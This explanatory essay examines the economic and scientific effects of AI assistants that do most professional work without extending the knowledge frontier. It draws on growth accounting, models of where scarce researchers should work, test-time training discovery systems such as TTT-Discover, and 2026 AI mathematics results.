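# AI assistants that do most human work but do not extend human knowledge: economic and scientific effects

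## The scenario and the economic terms it needs

The assistant scenario is a possible course for artificial intelligence (AI) in which one system has most human skills and runs cheaply in many copies, but falls short of the best human researchers. Such a system could draft a contract, keep a firm's accounts, write ordinary software and explain any textbook, but would seldom or never discover anything new. Most paid work applies existing knowledge, whereas long-run gains in living standards have come largely from new discoveries. An AI that took over the work and left discovery to people would therefore change the economy differently from an AI that did both.

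The scenario requires one system that can do the work of many occupations but remains less capable than the researchers who move the knowledge frontier, meaning the best answers and methods that anyone has at a given time. The system must also have a large economic effect, because its failure to discover anything would matter little if firms hardly used it.

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is close to the opposite of the assistant in this scenario. It does one scientific task better than any person but cannot do an office job. People disagree about whether breadth or exceptional skill matters more. *Beyond the AI Hype*, a report from the European think tank CFG, recommends judging AI's potential by what it does best, such as protein folding, because people can choose to use AI only where it beats them. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in their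 *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, draw a different lesson from the economist Ben Jones's work on AI in research. (Transformative AI is AI whose effect on the economy is comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution.) Jones finds that covering many tasks matters more than superhuman skill at a few, because physical experiments, regulatory approval and slow adoption limit what even a highly capable AI can achieve. If Jones is right, an assistant's breadth could make up for much of its lack of superhuman skill.

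### Where the scenario stands among definitions of AGI

Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) differ widely, and the assistants would meet some of them. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as an AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper's test covers ten abilities, including reading, reasoning and memory, each weighted at 10 percent. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27 percent and its successor GPT-5 scored 57 percent, with zero for storing new long-term memories. Few well-educated adults work at the frontier of a science, so a system could score 100 percent and never discover anything. It might also be worth little to an employer, because the test leaves out the specialised know-how that firms pay for and that the scenario's assistants would need. For this reason, Hendrycks and colleagues describe their target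 as human-level AI, not "economy-level AI".

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, sets a higher bar by defining AGI as a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) quotes and criticises this definition. The assistants would not meet it, because original research is a cognitive task that some humans can do. *AGI*, a short survey by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, collects several more definitions. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work". The assistants could plausibly meet this definition, since frontier research is a small part of that work. Google DeepMind researchers grade AGI in five levels, and the assistants would fall short of at least the top level, where an AI outperforms every skilled human.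 Other definitions are based on economic results instead of abilities, either $100 billion in profits or world output growing by 10 percent a year. One person could therefore say that AGI has arrived and another that the assistant scenario holds, and they could both be right.

*The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes AI well beyond the assistants in this scenario. It repeats an earlier definition of "powerful AI", which Amodei sums up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". This AI is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and can prove unsolved theorems. It works alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks, and it runs in millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Nearly all of this would fit the assistants too, except that they have the abilities of competent professionals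 rather than geniuses.

That difference affects how much of the recent economic research applies to the assistants. Agrawal and colleagues asked the contributors to their volume to assume that transformative AI exists, and offered Amodei's "country of geniuses" as one description of it. Results that depend on the AI's genius do not apply to the assistants, but results that depend only on cheap and plentiful skilled work may.

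### Three versions of the ceiling

A ceiling on AI can mean three things. In the strict version, AI cannot extend human knowledge, however much anyone spends on it. In the cost version, AI can extend knowledge, but people do the same research for less money. In the partial version, AI extends knowledge in some fields but not others.

The strict version is false for mathematics, where by late 2026 AI systems had solved major problems that had long been open. The partial version could still be true, with mathematics among the fields where AI makes discoveries. The cost version could also be true wherever people remain the cheaper source of new results.

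The kind of limit matters in practice. A strict limit would remain however far the price of computing fell. A cost limit depends only on relative prices, so it could end once chips or algorithms became efficient enough, with no change in what AI can do in principle. Under a partial limit, the effects depend largely on which fields AI can advance. If AI could discover theorems but not drugs or materials, most of the practical benefits of science would still depend on people's research.

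### "A Medium Scenario"

Chapin Lenthall-Cleary, Cole Gaboriault and Alicia Lopez told the cost version as a story in "A Medium Scenario" (June 2025). They were responding to a call for alternatives to "AI 2027", a well-known scenario in which AI soon far surpasses people. They use "medium" to mean a future in which AI has large effects without becoming superintelligent.

In the scenario, AI agents become about as reliable as people by the summer of 2026 but still get off track on long projects. Over the following winter, the best models are slightly less intelligent than an ordinary smart person, and each further gain takes a lot of computing power. That level of intelligence is enough for most jobs, so companies that sell AI workers feel less pressure to make them smarter. Some keep trying, because AI research is among the valuable jobs that need more intelligence.

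Drop-in workers, AI agents that can take over an employee's job as it is, arrive in spring 2027. About four percent of people are still smarter than the best models. The models are only just able to advance AI research, and they waste so much computing power doing it that the smartest humans are still much better value. The same is true in other frontier fields. By the following winter, automating part of AI research is just worth the cost, but the gain is small because the models cannot get much smarter for a given amount of computing.

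The ceiling on AI intelligence does not protect employment in the story. Unemployment passes 10 percent in January 2028, and general-purpose robots follow about a year later. In 2029 the economy grows by 20 percent a year while unemployment climbs to a quarter of the workforce. By 2035 medicine advances three times as fast as in the mid-2020s, mostly because AIs with encyclopedic knowledge run automated laboratories that test countless drugs, with an occasional very smart human directing a few of them. Physics does worse, and nobody ever completes it. In this story, then, the ceiling holds back fields that need rare insight much more than fields where patient testing brings results.

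The story depends on the assumption that human intelligence varies more widely than most people suspected, and that matching its upper end takes far more computing power than anyone can supply. Lenthall-Cleary and colleagues illustrate this assumption more than they argue for it. They also expect to be wrong about details, and very probably about larger matters.

The economic side of the story ran well ahead of real events in 2026. By the autumn of that year in the story, hiring for new knowledge work has fallen by more than two-thirds, and protesters are calling for job programmes or a basic income. In September, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* that the effects of AI on the labour market had so far been "relatively muted", even though use of AI had grown rapidly. They add that the effects could stay small or could be the very beginning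 of large ones. The story may therefore be early rather than wrong.

The story was right that AI would take over most short programming tasks in 2025. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that some of the strongest engineers he had met were handing almost all their coding to AI. He added in the same essay that AI was already substantially speeding up Anthropic's work on its next models. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but this does not look much like the story, in which AI research resists automation until the winter of 2027–28. The proofs in mathematics are even harder to reconcile with the story's models, which are a little less capable than an ordinary smart person. The actual year brought more capable AI and a calmer labour market than Lenthall-Cleary and colleagues imagined. In their story, AI transforms the economy by doing many kinds of work while the limit on its abilities holds.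 In mathematics, at least, AI passed that limit before it transformed the economy.

### A plateau in official scenarios

Governments have also considered what happens if AI stops improving. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has published four scenarios for AI by 2030. In two of them, progress halts or slows. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes all four in detail, using evidence up to October 2025.

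In "Progress Stalls", the best systems of 2030 closely resemble those of 2025, although firms keep putting them to new uses. AI succeeds about half the time at software tasks that would take a human expert four hours. Hobbs and colleagues compare this with passenger aircraft, whose speed rose rapidly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. In "Progress Slows", AI becomes a useful assistant that can use a computer, search the web and deal with people in a limited way on a user's behalf. It can complete software tasks that would take a human expert about two days. People still have to define the work clearly, supply the background and check important decisions.

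Neither "Progress Stalls" nor "Progress Slows" quite matches the assistant scenario. In "Progress Stalls", AI needs too much help to do most jobs. In "Progress Slows", it reasons at a researcher's level in fields such as mathematics and science but learns poorly on the job, which would keep it out of many ordinary jobs. Both describe a slowdown across all abilities at once, whereas in the assistant scenario everyday competence keeps improving while the best research stays out of reach. "Slow Burn", the slowest case in the UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030*, differs even more, because its AI outperforms people at only a minority of cognitive tasks.

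Hobbs and colleagues assign no probabilities to their scenarios. The experts they consulted generally expected an outcome in the range from "Progress Slows" to "Progress Continues", a third scenario in which AI handles many professional tasks that take a month, but all of them thought a wide range of outcomes plausible. Part of the slowest scenario is now out of date, because in it the AI of 2030 can do some university-level mathematics, and real systems had passed that level by late 2026. Hobbs and colleagues also raise the possibility of rapid progress through 2027 followed by a plateau, which has held up better. A plateau that began after AI had learned most jobs would be much closer to the assistant scenario than one that began in 2025.

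### Output, capital and productivity

Economists measure the effect of a technology like this mainly through productivity, or output per worker, which is the value of everything an economy produces divided by the number of people who work in it. Some use output per hour instead. According to Brookings, American productivity grew by more than 3 percent a year from the Second World War to the early 1970s and more than doubled.

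Output per worker can rise because each worker has more equipment, buildings or software to work with. This is capital deepening. It can also rise because the same workers and equipment produce more than before, and economists call that a rise in total factor productivity (TFP). A bakery that buys a second oven for the same staff has deepened its capital. If it finds a better order of work and bakes more bread with the old oven, its TFP has gone up. For a whole economy, the two add up as follows:

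growth in output per worker = growth in TFP + (capital's share of income × growth in capital per worker)

Korinek and colleagues assume that, without AI, output per worker would grow by 1.67 percent a year and TFP by 1 percent. In their model, capital per worker also grows by 1.67 percent a year and capital receives 40 percent of income, so capital deepening supplies the remaining growth of about 0.67 percentage points (0.4 × 1.67).

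TFP is a common measure of technology, but it does not measure discovery. A firm raises its TFP when it adopts a method its competitors have used for years, or when an AI writes a report for a tenth of what the same report used to cost. Assistants that never produced a new idea could therefore still raise TFP considerably.

How far a gain in one kind of work spreads to the whole economy depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input or task can replace another. If AI makes contract reviews 10 percent cheaper and the elasticity is 0.5, the value Korinek and colleagues use, firms will order only about 5 percent more, because extra reviews are a poor substitute for the other things a business needs. When the elasticity is below one, each task is essential, and no amount of one can make up for having none of another. When it is above one, firms can shift towards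 whatever has become cheap and use less of the rest. Published estimates fall on both sides of one, so the choice of 0.5 is a judgement.

### Level effects and growth effects

A level effect is a one-time increase in output, while a growth effect is a lasting increase in the rate at which output grows. Suppose that assistants make an economy 20 percent more productive and that firms take ten years to adopt them fully. Growth is then about 1.8 percentage points a year higher for those ten years, because 1.018 to the tenth power is about 1.2. If the economy would otherwise have grown by 2 percent a year, it grows by about 3.8 percent a year for a decade and then by 2 percent again. Output stays 20 percent above its old path.

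If the extra 1.8 points had been a growth effect, the first ten years would have looked the same. But after fifty years, output would be about two and a half times what it would have been without AI, instead of 1.2 times. A decade of fast growth is therefore not enough to tell which kind of effect is causing it. This also applies to the 20 percent annual growth in "A Medium Scenario". Much of that growth could come from replacing workers with agents and robots, which an economy can do only once for each job.

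The distinction also matters for deciding whether the assistants would count as transformative AI. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) requires AI to raise TFP growth to at least three to five times its historical average, as Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports. If that average is 1 percent a year, the threshold is 3 to 5 percent. A 20 percent gain over ten years, even if all of it came through TFP, would raise TFP growth to about 2.8 percent. The same gain over five years would raise it to about 4.7 percent, above the 3 percent minimum, and growth would then return to its old rate five years sooner.

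## Applying known answers and finding new ones

The assistant scenario depends on a line between using knowledge and creating it. A doctor who treats a common infection clearly uses knowledge, while a chemist who finds the first drug against a disease clearly creates it. Much skilled work lies between these extremes, so the assistants' usefulness depends on where that line falls.

### Knowledge-sharing and knowledge-creating AI

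In *Knowledge-Creating LLMs*, the economist Tom Cunningham (2026) divides large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, into two types. Knowledge-sharing LLMs learn from human judgement, so they can answer questions up to the limits of human expertise but rarely beyond. Knowledge-creating LLMs learn from real-world tests, such as whether a program runs faster, and can find answers that nobody had. In AlphaEvolve, for example, LLMs repeatedly rewrite an algorithm and keep what works. The system found a more efficient way to schedule work in Google's data centres. The assistants in this scenario are knowledge-sharing AI that covers most occupations.

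Cunningham expects knowledge-sharing and knowledge-creating AI to attract different users. Knowledge-sharing AI helps most with questions that are new to the user but not to the world. Junior staff should therefore use it more than senior staff, and lawyers should use it more for medical questions than for legal ones. It should also be more popular where public documentation is plentiful, as with common programming languages, than where a company keeps its methods private. Cunningham writes that these predictions seem to fit the data, but does not test them. Knowledge-creating AI would appeal to those who gain from being first, such as drug developers, trading firms and AI companies.

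Asking a chatbot a question once reveals roughly what an expert would think, and asking again adds little. On an unsolved problem, however, more computation can keep helping. Cunningham suggests that using billions of tokens (the word fragments that an LLM reads and writes) on a single problem could be worthwhile if many people could use the solution.

Cunningham expects this to affect how companies sell AI. An existing answer is useful to many customers at once, so a company does best by selling cheap access to everyone. But a new answer is often worth most to whoever has it alone, so companies might keep their discovery systems to themselves or license the results to partners. In January 2026 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that licensing and payment by results would become part of the business as AI moved into research. The argument is convincing for trading algorithms and patentable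 drugs but weaker for theorems, which nobody can patent.

Cunningham calls the distinction a continuum, partly because many problems that look unique are versions of a few general ones. A delivery company planning its routes faces a well-studied type of optimisation problem, even if no other company has the same vans and customers. An AI can recognise the type and apply the best known method, which produces a plan that nobody had before. Only improving the method would advance knowledge of the general problem. Assistants could therefore solve many problems that seem new to the people who bring them.

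### What known answers already imply

An earlier note, *A Knowledge-Sharing Model of LLMs* (Cunningham, 2025), gives this idea a geometric form. Each question is a list of features, each with the value +1 or −1. The right answer is the sum of the features, each multiplied by a weight that nobody can observe directly. People and chatbots both use the questions whose answers they have seen to estimate the answers to others.

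House prices make a simple example. Suppose that three features decide how far a house's price lies above or below the average: city or country, new or old, and large or small. Three estate agents have each sold one house in the city. The large new one sold for $110,000 above the average, the small new one for $50,000 above and the large old one for $70,000 above. None of them has sold a small old one. The three sales nevertheless imply its price:

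small old = small new + large old − large new = 50 + 70 − 110 = 10

It should sell for $10,000 above the average. Geometrically, the new question lies in the space spanned by the old ones, meaning that someone can reach it by adding, subtracting and scaling them. The three sales determine the price of all eight possible kinds of house.

When a question lies outside that space, the expected squared error is

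σ² × (squared distance from the question to the space)

where σ² is the initial uncertainty about each weight. With only the two new city houses known, the large old one has a squared distance of 2, because nobody can yet separate the effect of being new from the effect of being in the city. Averaged over all possible questions, the error equals σ² times the number of features minus the number of independent questions seen. In the example it starts at 3σ² and falls by σ² with each sale, until it reaches zero.

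In the same geometry, a person gains from consulting a chatbot only when part of the question is unfamiliar to the person and overlaps with what the chatbot has seen. If the person also knows something relevant that the chatbot lacks, the two do better together than either does alone. Cunningham suggests that people mostly use chatbots as advisers because many questions depend heavily on the person's private knowledge.

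Combining knowledge is usually harder than it is in the model, where past answers are exactly right and features simply add up. If buyers paid a special premium for small old houses in the city, the sum would be wrong, and only a real sale would reveal the right price.

### Distance from the frontier

Carnehl and Schneider (2021), in *A Quest for Knowledge*, offer another way to measure distance, which several later papers on AI have adopted. They arrange the questions in a field along a line, with similar questions close together. The answers follow a Brownian motion, a continuous random path, so neighbouring questions have similar answers. A known answer is therefore a much better guide to nearby questions than to distant ones.

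Someone who acts on a question gets a payoff of 1 for a perfectly accurate action and less as the error grows. Beyond the last known answer, the uncertainty equals the distance d, and acting is worth on average

1 − d/q

where q measures how much error people can tolerate. Beyond a distance of q it is better to do nothing, which is worth 0. Uncertainty is lower between two known answers, because both help. If they are a distance X apart, it peaks at X/4 in the middle, so people can act on every question in the gap as long as X is no more than 4q.

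These formulas can be used to compare discoveries. A short step beyond the frontier brings few new questions within reach, while a very long one leaves the questions in between uncertain. The best distance is 3q. Once a gap between known answers is wider than about 4.3q, filling it is worth more than stepping outwards. Researchers who must put in the effort themselves never step out further than 3q. Carnehl and Schneider find that a patient society may still want to reward "moonshots" beyond 3q, because later researchers can fill in the gap they leave.

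Carnehl and Schneider illustrate the model with proteins. Proteins with similar amino acid sequences tend to have similar shapes, so each shape that biologists determine in the laboratory helps to predict others. They also cite Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine, which took a weekend to develop because the relevant proteins resembled ones that scientists already knew. The vaccine was enormously valuable even though it was close to existing knowledge. An answer's distance from existing knowledge measures how hard it is to infer but is a poor guide to its importance. The model leaves out importance by valuing all questions equally.

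### Where scarce researchers should work

In *Genius on Demand*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) use a simplified version of this line to ask who should answer which questions. Questions arrive evenly along a line from 0 to 1, and the only known answer is at the midpoint. A manager gives each question to a routine worker or to a genius.

Routine workers extrapolate from the known answer, so their work is worth 1 − d/q up to a distance of q and nothing beyond it. Geniuses work out the exact answer afresh, at a cost that rises with the square of the distance. Their work is worth

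1 − ηd²

where η measures how costly new knowledge is to create. Scarce geniuses should go where they add most compared with a routine worker. Up to a distance of q, they add d/q − ηd². Beyond q, where routine workers are no use, they add the full 1 − ηd². If η is no more than 1/(2q²), this advantage is largest exactly at q, so the first geniuses should work at the edge of what routine workers can do. As their numbers grow, they should spread both inwards and outwards.

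Agrawal and colleagues then assume an unlimited supply of AI geniuses, which may be less efficient than human ones. In their model, once managers have adjusted, the AI completely replaces routine workers unless its costs are very high, and human geniuses move to the questions furthest from existing knowledge.

The assistant scenario is the other case: AI supplies unlimited routine workers and people remain the only geniuses. Suppose that q is 0.3, η is 2 and there are enough human researchers to answer a fifth of all questions. Half of them work on each side of the known answer, in a band 0.1 wide. The best position for the band is where the researchers' advantage is equal at both ends. If it starts at a distance a, this means

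a/0.3 − 2a² = 1 − 2(a + 0.1)²

which gives a = 0.2625. People therefore answer questions at distances from about 0.26 to 0.36. Assistants answer everything closer, which is 52.5 percent of all questions. The remaining 27.5 percent go unanswered, and extra assistants cannot reduce that share because the questions lie beyond their range. Doubling the number of researchers would cut it to about 15 percent.

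The type of AI therefore changes which questions people should work on. With unlimited AI geniuses, the same researchers would move out to questions at distances between 0.4 and 0.5. They do the most good with assistants by working near the point where the assistants' answers become unreliable. More than a third of their time then goes to questions that assistants could answer, but so badly that an exact answer to one of these is worth more than an exact answer to a harder question.

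*Genius on Demand* assumes there are enough routine workers for every question they can usefully answer, so assistants would make routine answers cheaper without adding any. The gain would be larger where trained professionals are scarce. With no routine workers, researchers would do best to answer the easiest questions, those within 0.1 of the known answer. The total value of all answers would then be about 0.20, on a scale where perfect and costless answers to everything would be worth 1. With unlimited assistants, researchers could move to questions further from the known answer, and the total would rise to about 0.46. Unlimited AI geniuses as efficient as people would raise it to about 0.83.

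The model also implies that the cost version of the scenario holds only while AI discoveries cost more than they are worth. It is not enough for AI research to cost more than human research, because human researchers are scarce and a less efficient AI would still be worth using on the questions they have no time for. In the example, AI could answer some questions beyond the assistants' range if its η were less than about 5.6 times the human value, and all of them if its η were less than twice the human value.

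### When discoveries become public

The unanswered 27.5 percent also depends on Agrawal and colleagues' assumption that the knowledge geniuses create is "ephemeral", meaning it answers one question and then disappears. Real researchers publish their findings, which assistants could then use.

If researchers answered just the two questions at the ends of the line and published the results, assistants could usefully answer every other question on the line, according to Carnehl and Schneider's formula for gaps. The total value of answers would be about 0.72, much closer to the result with unlimited AI geniuses than to the 0.46 without publication. Real fields have no fixed ends, so there would always be questions further out. Still, a few human discoveries could give assistants a lot of new work.

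In *A Quest for AI Knowledge*, Gans (2025) models how researchers would respond to AI of this kind. In the model, the AI perfectly answers questions that fall between two known answers, if those answers are close enough together, but it cannot answer questions beyond the frontier of knowledge. For example, if researchers know what a drug does at 10 and 50 milligrams, the AI can predict its effect at 30 but not at 100.

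A discovery is then worth more if it lies close enough to an earlier one for the AI to answer the questions between them. When research costs almost nothing, researchers without AI would choose steps of 3q. They ignore an AI with a range below 1.5q, because shortening their steps to match it would lose too much. If its range is between 1.5q and 3q, they do shorten their steps to match, which Gans calls "working to the AI". If its range is longer than 3q, they lengthen them. A moderately capable assistant could therefore make research less adventurous, while a better one could make it more adventurous. Gans regards the shorter steps as efficient, because the AI can then answer everything in between. In this part of the model, the AI helps the people who use discoveries. The paper's current summary adds that AI which helps scientists do research makes work in established areas cheaper, which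 encourages them to consolidate those areas.

### Beating each expert without passing them all

An AI system can draw on more knowledge than any one person has, even if all of it is already known to someone. Researchers call it "transcendence" when a model that imitates people outperforms the best of them. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang et al., 2025) describes three ways this can happen: averaging out errors, choosing the right expert and generalising across experts.

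To test them, Abreu and colleagues built an artificial world of connected facts with fictional names, so that the models could not have been trained on the facts before. They simulated experts who each knew part of this world, generated short texts from what each expert believed, and trained small language models on the texts.

In the test of averaging, each expert was right about only 20 percent of the facts, but a model trained on 100 of these experts answered more than 80 percent of questions correctly. The experts' mistakes were random and scattered over many wrong answers, while those who were right all agreed, so the most common answer was usually correct. This worked only when the model gave its most probable answer. When it chose among answers in proportion to their probability, it did little better than the individual experts. Earlier research found a similar effect in chess, where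 a model reached a rating of 1500 by imitating players rated 1000.

Averaging fails when most people share the same misconception. A model can then do better by following experts, if they write more about what they know than about what they don't. With enough experts who knew different areas, the models became almost perfectly accurate, even when each expert knew only 1 percent of the facts.

Generalising was harder. The model had to connect two facts that no single expert knew together. For example, one expert might know where a person was born and another who governs that town, and the question would be who governs the person's birthplace. The model got 34 percent of these questions right, compared with 20 percent for a simple shortcut based on which words tended to appear together. When it wrote out the intermediate step, it got more than 60 percent. Abreu and colleagues point out that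 this turns the task into two separate lookups, each needing only the right expert. The models were tiny by current standards, so the scores are a poor guide to what today's systems can do.

The model did not exceed the experts' collective knowledge in any of these tests. In the averaging test, about 20 of the 100 experts knew any given fact, so the group knew practically all of them. The model scored 80 percent, far above each expert but below the group as a whole. Even the answers that connected two experts' facts followed from information already in the texts. Abreu and colleagues say that their framework leaves out "skill discovery", which is closer to what a frontier researcher does. An assistant could therefore diagnose better than every individual doctor without adding to what the medical profession knows.

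### Hard cases

Compiling what many experts each partly know can slightly extend human knowledge as well as share it. For example, an assistant might collect every published measurement of a material's strength and average out the errors. Its estimate may be more accurate than any that existed before, even though the assistant has done no experiment.

Connecting facts from two fields can extend knowledge much further. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) gives the example of the Hubble Space Telescope, whose flawed main mirror blurred its first images. Scientists sharpened the images with algorithms that doctors later adopted, saving many lives. An assistant that knew both astronomy and medicine might have suggested the medical use without inventing anything. Carnehl and Schneider's line represents such cases badly because it covers a single mature field, while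 the distance between two fields depends on what the researcher or system already knows. A method that is remote for a specialist may be familiar to a system that has read both literatures. But most combinations of ideas produce nothing useful. If an assistant suggests a thousand and people have to work out which one is worth testing, people are still doing much of the discovering.

Replicating a study is hard to classify because it repeats a known method but may produce new knowledge. An assistant with a laboratory or the original data could follow the published instructions. If the result did not reappear, people would have reason to doubt an answer they had relied on. Replication has no value in the models in *A Quest for Knowledge* and *Genius on Demand*, where every known answer is assumed to be correct. In practice, assistants could make science considerably more reliable by replicating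 studies, even if they had no original ideas.

Adapting a method to a new factory is mostly application, but it can require new facts. An assistant may have access to every published way to reduce defects in a product and still be unable to explain why one machine overheats in the afternoon until somebody takes measurements. Garicano (2025), in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, a comment on *Genius on Demand*, uses the term "packaging cost" for the cost of turning a messy need into a task that AI can do. This includes specifying the job, supplying the right data and checking the result. In a factory, this work may cost more than the assistant's advice. The engineers' findings are new but may be useful only in that factory, so they do little to advance engineering knowledge.

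The distinction between applying knowledge and extending it has to take into account how difficult it is to get from what is known to the answer. Checking only whether existing answers already imply the new one works for the house prices but fails for mathematics. Every theorem follows from its axioms, so a proof needs no new observation, yet proving a famous conjecture clearly extends human knowledge.

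That difficulty varies between fields. Cunningham argues that thinking harder can replace collecting data when a subject has a simple hidden structure, and that many subjects that once looked complicated turned out to have one. Without such a structure, only new data will help. An AI could therefore make discoveries in one field and only assist in another, even if it reasons about equally well in both.

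The strict version of the scenario is therefore hard to sustain outside mathematics too. An AI with the skills of most professions could combine knowledge from them in ways no individual can, and some of the results would be new to everyone. The scenario makes more sense if assistants make modest discoveries close to what people already know, while more distant discoveries still depend on human researchers.

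## Whether learning from people limits AI to what people know

The assistants would leave discoveries far beyond current knowledge to human researchers only if something kept AI close to what people already know. The most common explanation for such a limit is that AI learns from people, so it can become about as good as they are but not much better.

### The case for a ceiling

A language model first learns to predict the next word in text that people wrote. Its developer then collects ratings of its answers from paid raters or customers and trains it to give the kind of answer they rate highly. This is how developers make what Cunningham calls knowledge-sharing AI, which can outperform any single expert but rarely goes beyond what the experts collectively know.

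If someone had trained a chatbot in the year 1500, nearly every text in its training data would have made it unlikely to say that the Earth orbits the Sun. If it had said so anyway, nearly every rater would have marked the answer wrong, and training on those ratings would have made the answer rarer still. Raters have a similar problem with questions that nobody has answered, because they can rate a convincing mistake as highly as the truth.

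To go further, a model would need information that people do not have, and much of that has to come from measuring the world. Cunningham argues that once a model has found all the documented facts, only new facts can improve its answers to factual questions. Collecting them is slow and expensive. An AI biologist would still need a laboratory, and an AI that studied AI would still need chips for its experiments.

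This argument applied fairly well to the chatbots of 2023. But it depends on people judging the answers, and for some kinds of work, developers no longer train their models that way.

### Replacing the human judge

Developers now also train models on tasks whose results a computer can check, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model makes many attempts at a task, such as writing a program that sorts a list. A checker runs each program on test cases and gives it a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. The training algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the successful ones more likely.

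Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it, so nobody has to know the answer in advance. Finding which two numbers multiply to 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 does. Similarly, a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof written in the programming language Lean. The result depends on whether the proof is valid, regardless of who wrote it or whether any mathematician would have thought of it.

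Human text still influences what the model tries. If the right approach is very different from anything people have written, the model may never attempt it, and the checker will have nothing to reward. More attempts help up to a point. If each attempt has a one in 10,000 chance of success, 25,600 independent attempts have about a 92 percent chance of succeeding at least once. If the chance were one in a billion, the same number of attempts would almost certainly fail. To find something very unusual, a system therefore has to improve its odds as it goes along.

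### Searching for a single answer

AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for improving algorithms, does this by building on its best earlier attempts. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how the system keeps a population of programs, each of which encodes a possible solution to one problem. A language model changes some of the better programs, and an evaluator, usually supplied by the user, scores the results. The best new programs become the starting points for further changes. Besides the scheduling method for data centres, AlphaEvolve found a simpler circuit design for a specialised chip and sped up the training of the language model it runs on.

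AlphaEvolve includes earlier attempts in its language model's instructions but does not train the model on them. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) compare the model to a student who can never internalise the new ideas behind an assignment. Their own system, TTT-Discover, continues to train its language model on its attempts at a problem while it works on that problem. This partly answers the claim that AI can only go further with new data from the world.

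TTT-Discover starts with a description of the problem and a program that scores every candidate solution. A discovery is any solution that scores higher than the best one known. In each of 50 rounds, the model generates 512 attempts, starting from promising earlier solutions, and the training algorithm updates the model on the results. A full run costs about $500.

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average score, which is the wrong goal for a search that needs only one excellent answer. TTT-Discover instead maximises

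log E[exp(βR)]

where R is the score, E is the average over the model's attempts and β sets how much weight the best attempts get. Suppose that one approach always scores 1, while another scores 2 once in a hundred tries and 0 otherwise. The first has the higher average, 1 against 0.02. But the second is better by this measure if β is above about 4.6, and in thousands of attempts it would almost certainly produce a 2. The system chooses its starting points in the same spirit. It favours earlier solutions by the best result they have led to, not the average, and adds a bonus for those it has seldom tried.

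The results range from large improvements to tiny ones. On one type of graphics chip, TTT-Discover's code for a standard calculation ran in 2,198 microseconds, compared with 4,531 for the best human entry in a competition. In a past programming contest, it scored 567,062 against the human winner's 566,997. It also improved the best known answer to a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The problem is to split the numbers from 1 to 2n into two equal groups so that the most common difference between a member of one group and a member of the other occurs as few times as possible. People had shown that, when n is large, this minimum is at most 0.380927 times n. AlphaEvolve had lowered the bound to 0.380924, and TTT-Discover lowered it to 0.380876, an improvement 16 times as large as AlphaEvolve's.

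Yuksekgonul and colleagues did all this with an openly available model that was far from the strongest of its time. In another example of how much the search method matters, Cunningham reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 made a piece of code 190 times faster with the company's standard tools and 427 times faster with experimental ones. Knowing what is in a model's training data therefore doesn't help much in predicting the best answer the model can reach when it has a checker and time to search.

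Both AlphaEvolve and TTT-Discover still depend on people to define what counts as better. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months working out the right constraints and scoring rules. A later system, described in *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026), reduces the computation needed for the search by training only a small model that suggests high-level changes, while the much larger model that writes the solutions stays unchanged. It still depends on people in the same way, because it needs a program that can score every candidate.

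### The results of 2026

In the second half of 2026, AI went from improving numerical records to solving famous problems. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe flowing liquids and gases. It is one of the seven Millennium problems, each with a million-dollar prize. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), OpenAI wrote out the full result in Lean.

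On October 6 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems from most areas of mathematics. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI's model fully solved 63 percent of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27 percent. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so it made no reported progress on roughly nine in ten.

The release also undermines the cost version of the assistant scenario in mathematics. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that a typical result took $100 to $1,000 of computing. Even at $1,000 each, all 4,000 attempts would have cost $4 million, or about $11,000 for each of the 372 problems. That is much less than a mathematician's yearly salary, and many of these problems had gone unsolved for decades. The $11,000 figure excludes what OpenAI spent developing the model, and a few of the hardest results probably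 took far more computing.

One of the proofs settled the Unique Games Conjecture. The result implies that for many optimisation problems, no efficient algorithm can do even slightly better than a standard method of approximation, unless a very large class of hard problems turns out to be easy. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years. Moshkovitz found the paper horribly written but said that it "invents a completely new bizarre code", unlike those that researchers had been using. Another proof in the same release showed that randomness adds no power to computers with very little memory.

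Another result concerned matrix multiplication, a basic operation in scientific computing and AI. With the method taught in school, doubling the width and height of the matrices takes 8 times as much work. Volker Strassen reduced this factor to 7 in the late 1960s. OpenAI's October method reduces it to about 4.8, because the number of steps grows as the width to the power 9/4. On November 24 OpenAI proved that no method can achieve a lower exponent.

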